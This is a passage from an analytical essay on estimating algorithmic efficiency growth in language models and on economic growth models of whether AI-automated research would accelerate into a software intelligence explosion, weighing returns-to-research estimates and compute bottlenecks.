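One argument that the rate has increased rests on reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent example. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match early reasoning models such as o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions and two sets of mathematics problems. That is slightly more than the 7.2-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the Transformer.

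Capabilities have also risen faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Ho and colleagues found a break in the same month, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The two findings are not independent, because the index uses Ho and colleagues' method with different units.

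Another measure gives somewhat more independent support. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take people. According to Epoch AI, growth in this time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024.

The break in the index is less certain than the near doubling suggests. Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which progress never accelerated, and it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They had decided in advance to flag only an acceleration of at least twofold, and the acceleration in the real data was 1.95-fold, just below that threshold. Index values from before 2023 are also highly uncertain, which makes the estimate of the earlier slope less reliable.

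The timing doesn't quite match the release of reasoning models either, since the estimated break came several months before o1. Slow progress in the year after GPT-4 may have affected where the fitted line bends. GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored only 1.67 a year later.

### From faster capability growth to a higher efficiency rate

Faster growth in capability implies a higher efficiency rate only if compute growth didn't speed up by enough to explain it. The relation C = k ln F + b makes the argument precise. Suppose capability rises by c units in a year while training compute grows by a factor of g. The extra compute accounts for k ln g units of the rise, and converting the other c − k ln g units into a saving in compute gives

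efficiency rate = e^(c/k) / g.

If compute grew fivefold a year both before and after April 2024, in line with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the two slopes found by Ho and colleagues imply these rates:

| Capability gained from compute, k | Efficiency rate before | Efficiency rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 3.8 | 62 |
| 0.168 (their average) | 1.6 | 12 |
| 0.20 | 1.2 | 6.3 |

With the average k, a near doubling of capability growth raises the efficiency rate about sevenfold. Compute contributes the same number of units in both periods, so better methods must account for the whole increase. The exact rates are very uncertain because k is, but the efficiency rate rises for every value of k.

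Uncounted post-training compute weakens this inference. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pre-training and 1 on reasoning training in one year, then 500 on each the next year. A database that covers only pre-training would record fivefold growth, although total training compute grew almost tenfold. Using the total growth in the formula would halve the middle estimate from 12 to about 6, because the higher figure mistakes the uncounted compute for an efficiency gain.

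Missing compute could explain the entire acceleration only if total training compute had grown about 37-fold a year after April 2024. Growth that fast might have been possible briefly, while reasoning training went from a negligible share of training compute to a large one. It couldn't continue for long, because post-training could then grow only as fast as the developer's total supply of chips. But the calculation assumes that a unit of post-training compute raises capability as much as a unit of pre-training compute, and public data is too sparse to check this.

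GPT-5 seems to avoid part of the problem. According to a September 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's model from about six months earlier, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. With the average k, that improvement is equivalent to a 28-fold increase in compute. Since GPT-5 used less compute, the efficiency gain was more than 28-fold.

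But that comparison makes recent progress look too fast. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and o1 had already scored 2.28 before GPT-4.5 came out, so much of the 28-fold gain comes from adding reasoning, a technique that was already known. Epoch AI also wrote in the article's title that GPT-6 probably won't use less compute than its predecessor, so it didn't expect the saving to recur with every generation.

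### A single jump or a lasting change

A large invention can raise the measured rate for several years without changing the usual pace of progress. Suppose efficiency normally grows threefold a year, and reasoning models add a single tenfold gain. The measured rate is then 30-fold a year over a one-year window that includes the jump, 9.5-fold over two years, and 4.8-fold over five. The two-year figure is close to Ho's best guess of tenfold, although the underlying rate is threefold.

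The scores in Ho and colleagues' data show some of this pattern. The best score rose by 0.47 units between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1 in December, or about 0.9 units a year. It rose by another 0.37 units between o1 and GPT-5 eight months later, or 0.55 a year. Growth slowed after reasoning models arrived but stayed above the earlier rate of 0.352. This fits a jump followed by a moderately faster pace, though three models are not enough to establish it.

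The acceleration may also be confined to certain skills. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures had sped up, all of them concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, where a program can check answers automatically and so provide a training signal. A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, over the whole period. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

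To check whether developers had tuned their models to particular benchmarks, Ho and colleagues compared scores on benchmarks for which at least one leading developer had published results with scores on benchmarks for which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With the average k, however, that difference is equivalent to doubling compute. If tuning had added that much within a year, it would have doubled that year's measured efficiency rate. The comparison is between groups of benchmarks, so it can't show whether tuning has become more common.

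The gap between MIRI's estimate of 16 and the older estimate of 3 is weaker evidence of acceleration than any of the above. MIRI's estimate is a rate of catch-up progress, while the older one is an average for pre-training across the whole field. Plotting them on one timeline would show a fivefold acceleration even if neither kind of progress had changed speed.

Ho's best guess has a similar problem because it covers post-training and the older estimate doesn't. Multiplying a pre-training rate of 3 by Anthropic's informal estimate of 3 for post-training gives 9, even if pre-training progress hasn't accelerated. Ho writes for Epoch AI that he is uncertain about the rate before the recent rise of post-training and thinks it possible that progress has sped up.

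The evidence makes an acceleration around 2024 more likely than not for programming and mathematics. It doesn't establish a new rate that forecasters can extend for years, and it doesn't help much in determining whether pre-training methods have been improving faster.

### Rates stated by developers

Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year seems to directly support a speed-up. In a 2025 passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he wrote that his team's 2020 paper had suggested about 1.68 times a year and that the rate had probably risen significantly since. He described a steady supply of improvements, many equivalent to about 1.2 times the compute, some to about 2 times, and occasionally one to 10 times.

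Amodei's view that progress sped up deserves some weight, because developers have seen experiments that outsiders haven't. But the two numbers are not directly comparable. The first matches the rate that Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers, and Amodei noted that it left out "efficiency and hardware", which his new guess may include.

Hardware could account for part of the increase, since the essay cites 30% annual growth in the computing power a dollar buys. Dividing 4 by 1.3 to remove that growth leaves about 3.1, which would still include any gains from using chips more fully. Anthropic's figure for post-training is even harder to use, because the company gives no reasoning for it.

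### Why inference prices measure something else

Studies of inference prices often give rates close to those for training. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied what it cost to run models on benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. It related the logarithm of the price to score and date, and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the best-value models.

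To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can download and host these models, so sellers have little room to charge far above cost. The researchers then divided out the fall in hardware prices and estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of about 3 a year.

This is an estimate of inference efficiency, which a developer can improve by using more compute in training. The compute needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters for each token, while the compute needed to train it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. If a developer halves the parameters and triples the training text, each answer takes half as much compute but training takes 1.5 times as much. If the smaller model performs as well as the larger one, inference efficiency has doubled and training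 efficiency has fallen by a third.

The matching figure of 3 is mostly a coincidence. Gundlach and colleagues use a rule in which parameters grow with the square root of training compute. If developers always followed it, a threefold fall in the compute needed to run a model would imply a ninefold fall in the compute needed to train it. In practice, developers often train small models for longer or distil them from larger ones. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes distillation as the main reason inference has become cheaper.

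Prices also reflect improvements that don't reduce the number of operations. In their earlier analysis, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues estimated the gain at 3 to 10 times a year. They included gains from better scheduling and from quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits. The estimate also depended on the method. Regressions on open models gave about 3 to 4 times a year, while separate trends for each quality band averaged about 12.

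Prices aren't good evidence of acceleration either. *The Price of Progress* found that the price of the highest scores on a science benchmark fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A change in the mix of models could therefore look like a change in the rate. The earlier analysis found that prices across all models were falling more slowly by 2025, probably because there was less profit left to compete away.

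### Estimates for models released in 2026

The compute figures needed to estimate an efficiency rate are usually missing for the leading models of 2026. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), for example, collects benchmark results from 2018 to 2026, along with scores and prices for the leading models of July 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Readers can use such data to work out how much capability a dollar buys, but not whether a change came from a more efficient training method, a larger training run or a lower profit margin.

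Capability scores alone can't show efficiency gains either, because that also requires knowing how much compute was used. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 166, according to Epoch AI. It scored 170 on the mathematics version and 164 on the software engineering version. Even with a reliable compute figure, the efficiency gain would therefore differ by skill. Epoch AI's list of work on algorithmic efficiency contains no newer estimate of the overall rate than Ho's guess from February 2026.

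Outside estimates of compute would have to be fairly accurate to show whether the rate has changed. If the estimate for a 2026 model could be wrong by a factor of three either way, an apparent sixfold gain in a year could be anywhere from 2 to 18 times, a range that includes both the older pre-training rate and MIRI's median.

Analysts can make better estimates for models whose developers publish their size and the amount of training text. But if the data exclude the best closed models, the rate will mainly reflect how quickly other developers catch up. To learn whether frontier progress has accelerated, analysts would need the leading developers to disclose compute for pre-training and post-training, or to repeat the retraining experiments with their older methods.

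## How growth models turn the measured rate into returns to research

The efficiency rate describes how fast algorithms improved while companies kept hiring researchers and buying chips. It doesn't show what would happen if research effort stopped growing, or if it suddenly multiplied because AI systems took over the work. To estimate that, economists need a model that relates progress to research effort.

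Most work on AI borrows a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Economists call it semi-endogenous because progress comes from research within the model, but continues at a steady pace only if research input keeps growing.

### Jones's law and its steady state

Let A be algorithmic efficiency and F be research input, which could be a number of researchers or a mix of researchers and compute for experiments. The law gives the speed at which efficiency improves:

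dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × F^λ

The constant θ only sets the units. The exponent λ describes how well research effort adds up at any one time. If λ is 1, twice the input gives twice the speed. If λ is 0.5, it gives only 1.41 times the speed, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

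g_A = θ × F^λ / A^β

If β is positive, each gain in efficiency lowers the growth rate unless research input rises to make up for it. With both exponents at 1, a field that has doubled its efficiency needs twice as many researchers to keep improving at the same rate.

Now suppose the growth rate is constant. Then F^λ / A^β must be constant too, so its top and bottom must grow equally fast. If research input grows at a rate g_F, this means

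λ × g_F = β × g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_F.

In the steady state, efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate, which requires research input to grow exponentially too. The returns to research, r, are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If research input doubles once a year and efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year, r is 1.5. Cumulative research then grows as fast as yearly research, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles.

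In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) use the term "naive method" for dividing one growth rate by the other. The method suits rough estimates and needs only the two rates, both in log points (a threefold yearly gain is ln 3, or about 1.1).

### What r means once AI does the research

Suppose AI systems take over all research on algorithms and run on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so F is proportional to A. The law becomes

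g_A = constant × A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially, and if r is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the threshold with an automated researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles and the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, the second takes six papers, or three months for two researchers, and the third takes 18 papers, or four and a half months for four researchers, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes a month and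 a half, the third takes about five weeks, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but r is 0.63 in the first and 1.71 in the second.

Real efficiency can't become infinite, because an algorithm on a fixed set of chips can only get so good. Eth and Davidson accept that r must fall to zero as research approaches that limit, but they see no reason to think the limit lies just above human ability. They add that r is more likely to still be above 1 if full automation comes early.

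If λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one, which is 0.63 times when r is 3 and 1.35 times when r is 0.7. Progress can still be rapid for a while when r is below 1. In Eth and Davidson's example with r at 0.7, the first doubling after automation takes one month, and AI software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ. If r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last when λ is 1, and 0.84 times as long when λ is 0.5.

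### A calibration from OpenAI's growth

In November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r for language models from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. They used four numbers:

- OpenAI's spending on compute grew by 1.3 log points a year, or about 3.7 times.
- Its staff grew by 0.85 log points a year, or about 2.3 times.
- Compute has a weight of 0.67 in research input, which leaves 0.33 for staff.
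- Algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.1 log points a year, or 3 times.

The weight on compute comes from OpenAI's costs. In a competitive market, a company should spend on each input in proportion to what that input contributes. OpenAI's 2024 budget had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, so compute was 59% of the total. A more careful count, which includes stock given to employees and excludes non-research staff, gives about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used a value midway between the two.

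Research input therefore grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 log points a year, and r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96. That is slightly below 1, so on this estimate, research that AI had fully taken over would gradually slow down. Experiments also need compute, which automated researchers can't supply, so the effective return would be even lower.

The choice of weight makes little difference. With 0.59, r is 0.99, and with 0.75 it is 0.93. The efficiency rate matters far more:

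| Efficiency rate (times a year) | Log points a year | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 2.9 |
| 2.1 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| 3.2 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.79 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0.71 |

The break-even rate of about 3.2 times a year is the rate at which research input grew. Published efficiency rates lie on both sides of it, and the most commonly cited one is just below. The 2024 study's 95% interval of 1.8 to 6.3 times a year gives an r between 0.51 and 1.6. The wider interval from the later reanalysis, 1.5 to 64 times a year, gives an r between 0.35 and 3.6. So whether this model predicts acceleration depends on the disputed efficiency measurement, and better figures for OpenAI's budget would not settle that.

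A rate above 3 times a year is arguably a better choice. That figure is the usual estimate for pre-training alone, but Ho and Whitfill's research input covers all the company's spending on staff and compute, including work on post-training, so the rate should include post-training gains too. Ho's best guess of 10 times a year for all stages gives an r of 2, but his 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year gives values of r from 0.6 to 3.4. The still higher rates for catch-up progress shouldn't be used in a calculation about a leading company.

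The compute figure, by contrast, makes r too high, because it measures growth in spending and each dollar buys more computation every year. If that gain is 30% a year, the figure cited earlier for hardware, compute grew by 1.56 log points a year instead of 1.3. Research input then grew by 1.33, and r falls to 0.83.

Tadepalli's central estimate of the returns to efficiency research is also close to the threshold, at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. With his central efficiency rate of 0.92 log points a year, this implies that research input grew by about 0.86 log points a year, so his break-even rate is roughly 2.4 times a year instead of 3.2. AI progress accelerates without limit in 49% of his simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

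### Estimates from counts of authors and papers

Before company data were available for this purpose, researchers measured research input from publication records. Erdil and colleagues used OpenAlex, a database of academic work, to count the different authors who had published in each of four fields. For efficiency, they had only one average growth rate per field, taken from earlier studies. They combined the two using Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values (the prior) and narrows it using the data.

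| Field | Doubling time of efficiency | Naive r | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Every median is above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. The figure for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, measures how much experience the system needs rather than how much compute.

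For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues used a statistical fit in which efficiency doubled every nine months. The naive ratio then implies that the number of authors grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year. If efficiency instead doubled every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown found for image classifiers up to 2019, the same growth in authors would give an r of 0.82. The conclusion for vision therefore depends on the efficiency rate as much as the conclusion for language models does.

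The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty. The prior had a median r of exactly 1 and a 90% range from 0.027 to 37.5, and each field added a single data point. The individual exponents also look odd, since the median λ for vision is 1.41, which would mean that ten people working for one month achieve more than one person working for ten months. Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above 1 unrealistic, and hope that the ratio is more reliable than the individual exponents.

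The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers have tracked its strength for years. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of its efficiency and measured research input by the number of tests developers ran each day on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so a value above 1 can't be ruled out. The naive method gives 2.4.

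Ho and Whitfill later also applied the Bayesian method to language models, using the number of papers instead of the number of authors. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the central estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, but all three are very uncertain.

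Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. With the r of 0.96 that Ho and Whitfill derived from OpenAI's growth, progress in the same model gradually slows. The estimates of r differ mainly because company budgets grew much faster than the number of papers, so the same efficiency gain looks like a smaller return on research.

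### Adjustments for gains the studies leave out

Eth and Davidson start from the estimates of Erdil and colleagues and give the most weight to vision, because the other fields have less in common with leading AI systems. They also roughly estimate r for computer algorithms in general. Typical algorithms for very large problems became 28% more efficient per year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% per year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, which they say readers should treat with particular caution.

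They then make two upward adjustments:

1. Better post-training and faster ways of running models multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which could raise r by up to a factor of two.
2. New capabilities also make AI systems more useful for research, and efficiency studies don't fully capture them. This could double r again.

After these adjustments, their best guess is 1 to 4, which they lower to about 0.5 to 2 to account for a fixed amount of hardware.

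Both upward adjustments are weak. The first relies partly on Anthropic's unexplained estimate for post-training. It also counts the output of post-training research but not the people and compute that produced it. If post-training doubled efficiency growth but also required research input to grow faster, r would rise by less than a factor of two. The second is a judgement about how much capabilities matter, since no study measures them in the same units as efficiency.

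These sources also overlap, so their agreement on values above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks. Eth and Davidson rely on Erdil and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill use the same method and database as Erdil and colleagues, and Ho worked on both studies. Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, cite the result. The estimates from company data and from chess, which measure research input differently, are both slightly below 1.

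### A constant rate as an assumption

The calibration from OpenAI's growth assumes that efficiency has grown at a constant rate, because r equals the ratio of efficiency growth to research input growth only in the steady state. The result therefore can't serve as evidence that the rate is constant. Ho and Whitfill say the assumption is plausibly consistent with the evidence, but that the evidence is weak. Multiplying an r of 0.96 by research input growth of 1.15 gives efficiency growth of 1.1 log points a year, or a factor of 3, which is the same rate used to calculate r.

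The Bayesian estimates have a similar problem. Erdil and colleagues chose a prior under which research input and efficiency both typically grow exponentially at a steady rate, and they found that this choice affected the results considerably. A single average growth rate for each field can't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

The law itself shows which way the error goes when growth isn't steady. Taking logarithms of the equation for g_A and differentiating gives

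growth rate of g_A = λ × g_F − β × g_A.

If g_A is falling, the right-hand side is negative, so r is smaller than the ratio g_A / g_F. If g_A is rising, r is larger than the ratio.

Stockfish may be an example of the first case. Its efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests grew by 23%. With an r of 0.83, that growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. If the fitted model is right, most of the measured growth was temporary. Some of it came from a jump in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Language models may also have had a run of large gains that their research input can't sustain, in which case the naive ratio overstates r for them too.

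The apparent acceleration since 2024 would have the opposite effect. Suppose g_A is currently 1.1 log points a year and rising by about 20% a year. With β at 1, r is (1.1 + 0.2) / 1.15, or 1.13. With β at 0.5, it is 1.3. A lasting acceleration would therefore move r from just below the threshold to above it, but a one-off jump from reasoning models would look much the same without changing r.

A real test would need the growth rate of research input to change. If that rate halved in log points and r stayed the same, efficiency growth should eventually slow from 3 times a year to about 1.7 times, the square root of 3. If efficiency kept tripling each year, something other than the measured research would have to be driving it.

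That possibility is hard to exclude even for whole economies, which have much longer records. Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to American productivity from 1948 to 2014 and found an r of about 0.25. But productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together that the 67 years of data provided only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject the hypothesis that λ was zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. They could reject it for chess (p = 0.004), but the developers may have run more tests when they saw promising ideas, so part of the estimated effect could come from progress increasing the input.

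Researchers can't yet run the same test on language models because they have only an average growth rate for efficiency, not a year-by-year record. The naive ratio would be about 0.96 even if extra research had no effect.

### Research outside the companies

OpenAI's staff and compute account for only part of the research that improves its models. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which let a signal bypass some of a network's layers. Researchers had developed these for image recognition. Counting only papers on language would miss that work, and counting only one company's resources would miss nearly all academic research.

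Academic staff and compute probably grew more slowly than those of the leading companies, so including them would lower g_F and raise r. Suppose academia supplied half of the relevant research and its input grew by 0.5 log points a year, while the companies' half grew by 1.15. Total input would then grow by about 0.83 log points a year. If efficiency tripled every year, r would be 1.33, and the break-even rate would fall to 2.3 times a year.

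How much academic research to include is debatable. Ho and Whitfill note that methods from outside the major companies may be much less useful because they might not work in very large training runs. If so, the narrow measure could be more accurate. Erdil and colleagues describe the same difficulty in chess, where research input could include only people working on the best chess programs or everyone working on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so using it gives a lower r.

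Counting only employees as research labour also leaves out help from AI systems, which biases r upwards. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. If a company's staff doubles and each employee also gets more done, its research labour has more than doubled. The effect is probably modest for a calibration that ends in 2025, but one that included 2026 and counted only employees would attribute some of the AI systems' contribution to higher returns on human research.

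### Efficiency as a stand-in for intelligence

The model assumes that doubling A doubles research input. This holds when A measures inference efficiency, but the estimates of r for vision and language models use training efficiency. Eth and Davidson treat an r above 1 for training efficiency as a rough sign that r is also above 1 for inference efficiency, because the two have improved at similar rates.

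The exact relationship between training efficiency, A, and research input matters most when r is near the threshold. If research input grows as A to the power c, progress accelerates when c × r is greater than 1. If doubling training efficiency raises research input by only 41%, c is 0.5 and r must exceed 2. If doubling it raises research input 2.8-fold, because better models are much more productive, c is 1.5 and an r of 0.67 is enough. With an r of 0.96, any c above 1.04 leads to acceleration.

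Nobody has a good estimate of c, partly because adding more researchers can't make up for a lack of better ones. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. They are unsure whether correcting for this would raise or lower r. Greater intelligence may improve research far more than extra copies do, which would raise the effective r. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than effective compute, so using it as the measure of output would lower r.

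Tadepalli makes the same objection to the standard model. That model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore models the share of research tasks that AI can perform separately from its efficiency at those tasks, and requires both to improve fast enough. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of his simulations, so the disputed rate is no less important in his model.

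Forethought instead measures both kinds of progress in one unit. An improvement in capability counts as a doubling of AI software if it raises the systems' research output as much as running twice as many copies would. This makes research input proportional to A by definition. But Eth and Davidson admit that the unit is unclear until AI can do all of the research, so r can't be measured directly in that unit before the model uses it.

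## What limits the speed-up when AI does the research

Historical estimates of r come from periods when staff, chips and training runs all grew together. If AI systems took over the research, the number of researchers could rise a thousandfold while a company's chips stayed the same, and no historical growth rate covers that situation. The company might run short of compute for experiments or fail to find useful work for so many researchers at once. Its training runs would also stop growing, which could slow progress if past gains depended on that growth.

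### Compute for experiments

Researchers find out whether an idea works by training models with it, so they need compute as well as labour. The simplest way to combine the two is the Cobb-Douglas formula:

F = K^w × L^(1−w)

F is research input, K is research compute, L is labour (human or AI), and w is the weight on compute. A 1% increase in K raises F by w%. In the calibration from OpenAI's growth, w is 0.67.

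If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. L doubles but K doesn't, so F rises only 1.26-fold (2^0.33). Progress then accelerates only if r × (1 − w) is above 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive this condition in slightly different notation in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If w is about two thirds, r must be above about 3.

Few published efficiency rates are high enough for r to reach 3.03 (1/0.33). OpenAI's research input grew by 1.15 log points a year, so efficiency would have to grow by 3.49 log points a year, a factor of about 33. At Ho's best guess of 10 times a year and with experiment compute fixed, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.12 times as long as the last, instead of 0.71 times.

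Research could still become much faster than it is today. A thousand times as much labour with the same compute raises F about tenfold, so efficiency at first grows about ten times as fast. But growth then slows instead of accelerating further.

Cobb-Douglas assumes that more labour can always make up for a lack of compute, even if it takes more and more labour to do so. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula drops this assumption:

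F = [w × K^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists often give the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can replace any amount of compute. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements. In that case ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and F can never exceed w^(1/ρ) × K.

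In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses an example with ρ at −0.2 and equal weights. This gives a ceiling of 0.5^(−5), or about 30 times today's pace, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever. Epoch AI had earlier pointed to a σ of 0.7 in American manufacturing, which gives a ceiling of about 6 times today's pace. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy give ceilings between about 2 and 100 times.

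These ceilings are rather high because they assume equal weights. With OpenAI's weight of 0.67 on compute, a ρ of −0.2 gives a ceiling of about 7. Near any ceiling, extra researchers add almost nothing, so progress slows as ideas become harder to find.

Davidson considers the economists' estimates a poor guide to AI research and thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives several reasons:

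- The estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automation could change it by several orders of magnitude.
- Over longer periods, companies reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of ρ move towards zero. Fast AI workers might reorganise their research in days or weeks.
- The estimates measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in a survey gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best.
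- There may be several ways to improve AI, and researchers can choose the one that needs the least compute.

The first reason makes ρ more uncertain but doesn't make it higher. The third reason is stronger, but eight guesses are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

By the formula with equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research 10-fold when ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold when it is 0. A 100,000-fold increase speeds it up 20-fold and 316-fold respectively. Davidson's finding that a ρ of −0.2 makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold therefore understates the difference.

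A commenter on the post argued from history that compute and labour are not strong complements. Compute for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by only three or four. If they were strong complements, labour should have become the bottleneck by now, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as chips get cheaper. The commenter thought this was clearly not happening.

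The answer may depend on what counts as an experiment. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a fixed level of capability. Both inputs to research then double, F doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1. A sceptic can reply that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't increase the number of those, because it depends only on the ratio of total research compute to the compute of the largest run. Davidson answers that this number has fallen over the past ten years without slowing progress, and that researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller tests.

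Whitfill and Wu tried both versions on 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated σ from how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The companies shifted their spending towards compute, which suggests that they could use it in place of labour. The estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

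In the second version, the input is the number of near-frontier experiments. The price per experiment rose faster than wages because the largest models kept growing. The companies still spent a larger share on compute, which suggests that labour couldn't replace the experiments. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

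One test favours the second version. If the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changed it completely. However, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that every company used a third as much for research as for training every year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

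Even the ratio is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio this uncertain for a single year could easily have changed over ten years.

The choice between these versions matters more than most of the disagreement about the efficiency rate. With OpenAI's growth in research input, these are the rates above which fully automated research would accelerate:

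| How compute and labour combine | Condition for acceleration | Efficiency rate needed (times a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | r above 1 | 3.2 |
| Cobb-Douglas, compute weight 0.67 | r above 3 | 33 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | ideas get easier to find | no rate is enough |
| Any of these, if useful experiments double with efficiency | r above 1 | 3.2 |

### Gains that came from larger training runs

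Even for a company with plenty of compute for experiments, r could be too high, because past estimates may credit research with gains that came from training larger models, as Ho argues for Epoch AI. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured gain to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing, whose advantages over older methods grew with compute. Growth models attribute the whole gain to research, although some of it would have appeared without further inventions as long as training runs kept growing.

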